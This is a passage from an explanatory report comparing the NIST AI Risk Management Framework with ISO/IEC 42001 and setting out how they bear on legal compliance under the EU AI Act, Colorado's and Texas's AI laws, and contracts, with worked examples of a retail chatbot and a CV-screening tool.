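| Govern 1.3: decide how much risk management is needed | Clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 | A 2% tolerance | A repeatable process and a statement of applicability |
| Measure 1.3: involve independent assessors | Clause 9.2.2, internal audit | Testers who did not build the chatbot | An audit of the management system itself |
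| Measure 2.5: show that the system is valid and reliable | B.6.2.4, verification and validation | Results from 400 questions | Written criteria for using each test |

Matched passages concern similar work, but sometimes the similarity is slight. Manage 2.4 covers the means to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NIST matches it to guidance on intended use, documentation and development, but none of the 38 ISO controls expressly requires a way to switch a system off. The retailer should maintain one anyway, even if the auditor doesn't ask for it.

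The crosswalk also starts from NIST's list, so it omits some of what ISO adds, such as Clause 4.2 on the needs and expectations of interested parties. NIST made the crosswalk from the final draft of the standard, and it contains a few errors, such as labeling the guidance on AI policy "Customers" in one row. Anyone preparing for an audit should check the matches against the published standard, and again once NIST finishes revising its framework.

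### Whether certification changes anything

The number of organizations with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is unclear. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 management standards, including 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, but no total for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has reported rapid uptake, and LRQA predicted in 2025 broad adoption within two to three years. Both companies sell certification, and neither gave Infosecurity Magazine a figure.

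There also doesn't seem to be any independent evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 certification makes AI systems safer or changes how companies work. The closest evidence concerns ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. Preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada found that a 1% increase in ISO 14001 certifications was associated with a 0.14% fall in emissions per unit of GDP, according to *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) from Estonia's standards body, EVS.

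This is weak support for certifying AI management. Countries with more certificates may also have stricter environmental laws or less heavy industry. The Standards Council of Canada also accredits certifiers, so it has an interest in the answer. Even if the effect is real, it might not carry over to AI, because emissions have an agreed unit, while many organizations in the IAPP's survey lacked tangible metrics for AI governance. A more convincing study would compare errors or incidents at similar companies with and without certificates, before and after the audits.

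### Choosing NIST, ISO or both

Until such evidence exists, the best reason to certify is that customers ask for it. A company that uses one chatbot to serve customers will usually get more from the NIST AI RMF, which is free and offers more on testing. A company that sells AI to large businesses may need ISO/IEC 42001 to win contracts, and adopting it will cost less if the company already follows ISO/IEC 27001.

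Using both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF makes sense for a company that needs a certificate and also wants its systems to work well. The standard, which refers to NIST's framework, allows organizations to combine it with other frameworks. NIST's material can guide the testing of each system, while the ISO requirements for audits and reviews make it harder for staff to let the work lapse. Starting with NIST on one real system is probably better, because a company that begins with the certificate may write its policies before it understands its risks. A company might still start with ISO because an audit date creates a deadline, which a voluntary framework doesn't.

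If the large shop's contract would easily cover the cost of up to a year's preparation and the audits that follow, the retailer should begin building the management system now. Otherwise, it could offer the shop its test results and impact assessment, which contain more information about the chatbot than a certificate would.

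## What following a framework does for legal compliance

The IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* describes standards as benchmarks that "can demonstrate compliance with regulatory requirements". This seems to conflict with Davies's warning, also in the IAPP's material, that ISO/IEC 42001, like every ISO standard, is no substitute for complying with local law. Davies adds that it may not be "a golden ticket" for organizations with specific legal requirements.

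A voluntary framework has only the legal effect that a law, a contract or a court gives it. If a law says that following a certain standard counts as meeting a certain duty, a company can follow that standard to show that it meets the duty. Otherwise, the company has to show this in some other way, and its certificate is at most part of the evidence.

Both statements date from 2024, and much of the law has changed since. In 2026, the EU gave legal effect to a standard written for the AI Act, and Colorado repealed a law that would have rewarded companies for following the NIST AI RMF.

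### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 17 requires these providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

A provider can show in its own way that it meets Article 17, but the Act makes this easier for providers that follow a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators presume that these providers meet the requirements the standard covers, though they can still investigate.

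ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, but that does not create this presumption. The Commission would first have to cite the standard in the Official Journal. According to the foreword to the European edition (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023), the European standards body CEN approved the text unchanged on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it, with no obligation on companies to do so.

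The text also predates the final AI Act. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the Act, which kept it out of the harmonisation work. One difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organization set its own criteria for acceptable risk, while the Act requires providers to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

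EN 18286 is the standard written for Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in support of the Act. The Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Estonia's standards body, EVS, had already called it a harmonised standard in August in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), but a company that adopted it in August had to wait until October for the presumption of conformity.

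EN 18286 is for providers, so an employer that buys a screening tool can't use it to meet its own duties. It also leaves subjects such as cybersecurity and logging to other standards, so a provider's quality management could be presumed sound without any presumption that its tool is secure.

A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can build on its existing management system to comply with the Act. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says the company can use a mapping between that system and the Act's obligations. BSI sells both standards, but the advice is reasonable because both require documented processes and assigned responsibilities.

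Providers also have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) by the law firm White & Case. The regulation postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment screening and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Other high-risk rules will take effect in 2028.

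Some of the changes came sooner. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Having a management system or certificate does not make a banned use lawful.

### Colorado's repealed defense

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required deployers to use reasonable care when AI contributed to important decisions about people. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers could demonstrate that care with a risk management program consistent with the NIST AI RMF. In 2024 Jonathan Tam, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, noted that complying with the framework would also provide an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim if the defendant proves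 it.

No company ever used the defense, because the act never took effect. Legislators first postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), doesn't mention NIST or ISO and offers no defense to companies that follow a framework. Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, an IAPP news article written shortly before the signing, reported that the bill dropped the duty of care, risk management programs and impact assessments. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the law also removed the affirmative defenses. Their loss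 matters less because companies no longer have the duty of care that the defenses concerned.

Instead, companies must give people information about automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The law applies only if the technology "materially influences" a decision. David Stauss, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, told Duball that the attorney general's rules on this phrase would be significant in determining the law's scope. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* treats those rules as mandatory, but the statute only permits them. The rules it requires by 1 January cover explanations of adverse decisions and consumers' rights to correction and human review.

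The federal government has also opposed Colorado's approach. An executive order in December 2025 sought to limit state AI laws and named Colorado's, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the 2024 act. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress or a court can, but neither had by June 2026, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's challenge could still delay the new law, so companies should prepare for it to apply but check its status before January.

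### Texas's narrow defense

Since 1 January 2026, Texas has offered companies a legal defense based partly on following an AI risk management framework. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a court may not find a company liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognized AI risk management framework.

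Following the framework matters to this defense only if an internal review uncovers the violation. A company that discovers a violation through testing or a customer complaint can use the defense without following any framework. If the attorney general discovers the violation first, following the NIST framework doesn't provide the defense. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* makes compliance with the NIST AI RMF sound sufficient on its own, but the statute's wording doesn't support that.

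The statute doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001 either. ISO/IEC 42001 is internationally recognized and requires risk assessments, so a company could argue that the standard qualifies. An opponent could reply that it is a management system standard, and a court would have to decide. A company that wants the defense would do better to follow the generative AI profile as well, particularly if its product uses generative AI.

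Few private companies are likely to need the defense. The ban on discrimination covers only systems developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, made a similar point about the law's other bans in Alex LaCasse's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (IAPP, 2025). The statute also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a framework, although the attorney general can rebut this.

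Framework records are more likely to be useful in an investigation. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask for a system's purpose, the types of data behind it, its performance metrics, its known limitations and how the company monitors it. Staff who have worked through NIST's map and measure functions should already have most of this. A company has 60 days after a notice of violation to fix the problem. If it doesn't, penalties start at $10,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 for one the court considers incurable.

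The IAPP's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act compliance* includes a sample policy by attorney Fatima Naeem. The policy closely follows the attorney general's list and uses the generative AI profile, or another recognized framework, for monitoring after launch. It is a useful template, but it goes further than the statute in places. For example, it would have businesses tell everyone who uses an AI system that they are dealing with AI. The statute requires this only of government agencies and health care providers, though other companies may still want to do it.

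### Where no law mentions the framework

Many AI systems, including the retailer's chatbot, fall outside all these provisions. Clothing refunds are not on the EU's high-risk list, and Colorado's law doesn't cover decisions about them. The EU still requires the retailer to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but following NIST or ISO doesn't create a presumption that it has done so.

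If a customer loses money because of a wrong answer, a court may ask whether the retailer took reasonable care. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

The retailer's records could help it in a case like that by showing how it chose its test questions, why it set a 2% tolerance and what it did about the errors it found. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 similarly claims only that an organization conforming to the standard "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

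The same records could also help the customer. If they showed that the retailer found a 3% error rate against a 2% tolerance and launched the next day without explanation, they would be evidence that it knew about the problem and ignored it. A company that adopts a framework and then disregards the results may be in a worse position than its certificate suggests.

Following common practice doesn't guarantee legal compliance either. In the 1932 US case *The T.J. Hooper*, a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for receiving weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't provide radios either, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could take the same view of AI testing if the frameworks fell behind what careful companies could do.

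Tam advises companies that want to say they comply with the NIST AI RMF to go through every action in the Playbook and record whether it is relevant, why, and how they address it. This would produce good evidence, but it is a lot of work for a small company, which might start with the systems most likely to cause harm. Tam also warns companies not to waive the confidentiality of legal advice on AI risks, so staff should ask a lawyer how to handle such advice before copying it into a risk register.

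A contract can make a voluntary framework binding. California based its guidelines for state purchases of generative AI on NIST's framework. *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, by the security vendor Bright Defense, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a requirement in large companies' purchasing reviews. If the retailer promises a shop in a contract that it will keep its certificate, losing the certificate breaches the contract even if the chatbot works perfectly.

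A promise to "comply with the NIST AI RMF" is harder to enforce, because the framework has neither a certificate nor a fixed checklist. The retailer and the shop could write something more specific:

> The supplier will manage the chatbot's risks using version 1.0 of the NIST AI RMF. It will test the chatbot every three months on at least 2,000 real customer questions and send the shop the results within ten days. If more than 2% of the answers are wrong, the shop may suspend the chatbot without penalty.

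The first sentence sets a general approach, but a dispute would probably turn on the other two, which either side could check.

### A CV-screening tool in the EU and Colorado

Suppose a company sells employers in Germany and Colorado software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes the software. The company is the provider (Colorado's law calls it the developer), and the employers are deployers. The EU duties in the table apply from 2 December 2027 and the Colorado duties from 1 January 2027.

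| Duty | How the ISO records help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| EU: quality management | Policies, roles, internal audits and corrections | Fill the gaps against EN 18286, such as a strategy for complying with the Act |
| EU: risk management | Risk and impact assessments | Reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as technically feasible |
| EU: data | Records of the data's origin, quality and preparation | Look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and address them |
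| EU: technical documents | Design records, test results and event logs | Include everything the Act lists, and keep the documents for ten years |
| EU: human oversight | Information for users | Design the tool so that recruiters can understand and override its rankings |
| EU: steps before sale | Supporting evidence only | Assess conformity, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the tool |
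| Colorado: information for employers | Intended uses, data categories and known limitations | Describe known harmful uses, give instructions for human review and announce material updates |
| Colorado: record keeping | Version histories and change logs | Keep them for at least three years |
| Colorado: applicants' rights | Some of the facts employers will need | Employers must give notice, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, and offer correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review |

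The ISO records help with most of these duties but don't fully meet any of them. The gap is clearest before sale, when the provider of a hiring tool must complete a conformity assessment. The EU lets the provider do this itself, so the company has paid for an outside audit that the Act doesn't require and still has to do the assessment.

The certificate also doesn't protect the company if the tool discriminates. Suppose it shortlists 30% of men and 21% of equally qualified women. The company and the employer could face a claim under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The new statute holds each responsible for its share of the fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, with an exception for developers whose customers use a tool in ways it wasn't meant for. The company therefore can't rely on a contract to transfer this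 risk, although transferring risk is one of the four responses NIST suggests.

In Texas, the same gap between men and women wouldn't by itself prove a violation of the state's AI law, which requires intent. Federal employment law would still apply.

The company should start with the information for employers, since Colorado's deadline is less than a month away and the EU will require similar instructions. It should also test for discrimination now, because anti-discrimination law already applies. It can then spend 2027 comparing its management system with EN 18286 and preparing the EU documents.

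### "AI" and "super intelligence"

Companies that deal with the US government also have to handle the change in terminology behind NIST's "super intelligence" page. In *AI by any other name?*, an IAPP analysis of 30 September 2026, Jennifer Dickey, an associate attorney at the law firm Dykema, examines the previous day's order, which also introduced the abbreviation "SI".

The order applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. It uses the existing federal definition of AI, so for now "SI" covers the same systems. Nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. But state laws, company policies, suppliers' questionnaires and the frameworks still use "AI". Dickey sees the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not others.

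A misunderstanding could easily lead to a wrong answer. If a federal agency asked the CV-screening company to list its "SI systems", an employee might take the term in its older sense of machines far more intelligent than people, and answer "none". The company could prevent this with one entry in its glossary:

In US federal documents that follow the order of 29 September 2026, "super intelligence" (SI) means artificial intelligence as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Our AI inventory lists the systems we treat as AI. We should ask the legal team before answering any question about SI.

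The company should keep the term "AI" in its ISO documents because an auditor will compare them with a standard that uses it. It also shouldn't assume that the federal definition matches those in the EU and Texas, since each law has its own.

The glossary entry may need to change. The order gave the president's assistant for science and technology 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislation on a federal definition of "super intelligence" (SI) and on possible changes to existing laws that refer to AI. The proposal would change the law only if Congress passed it. If Congress adopted a different definition from the current one, companies would have to check again which of their systems count as SI.
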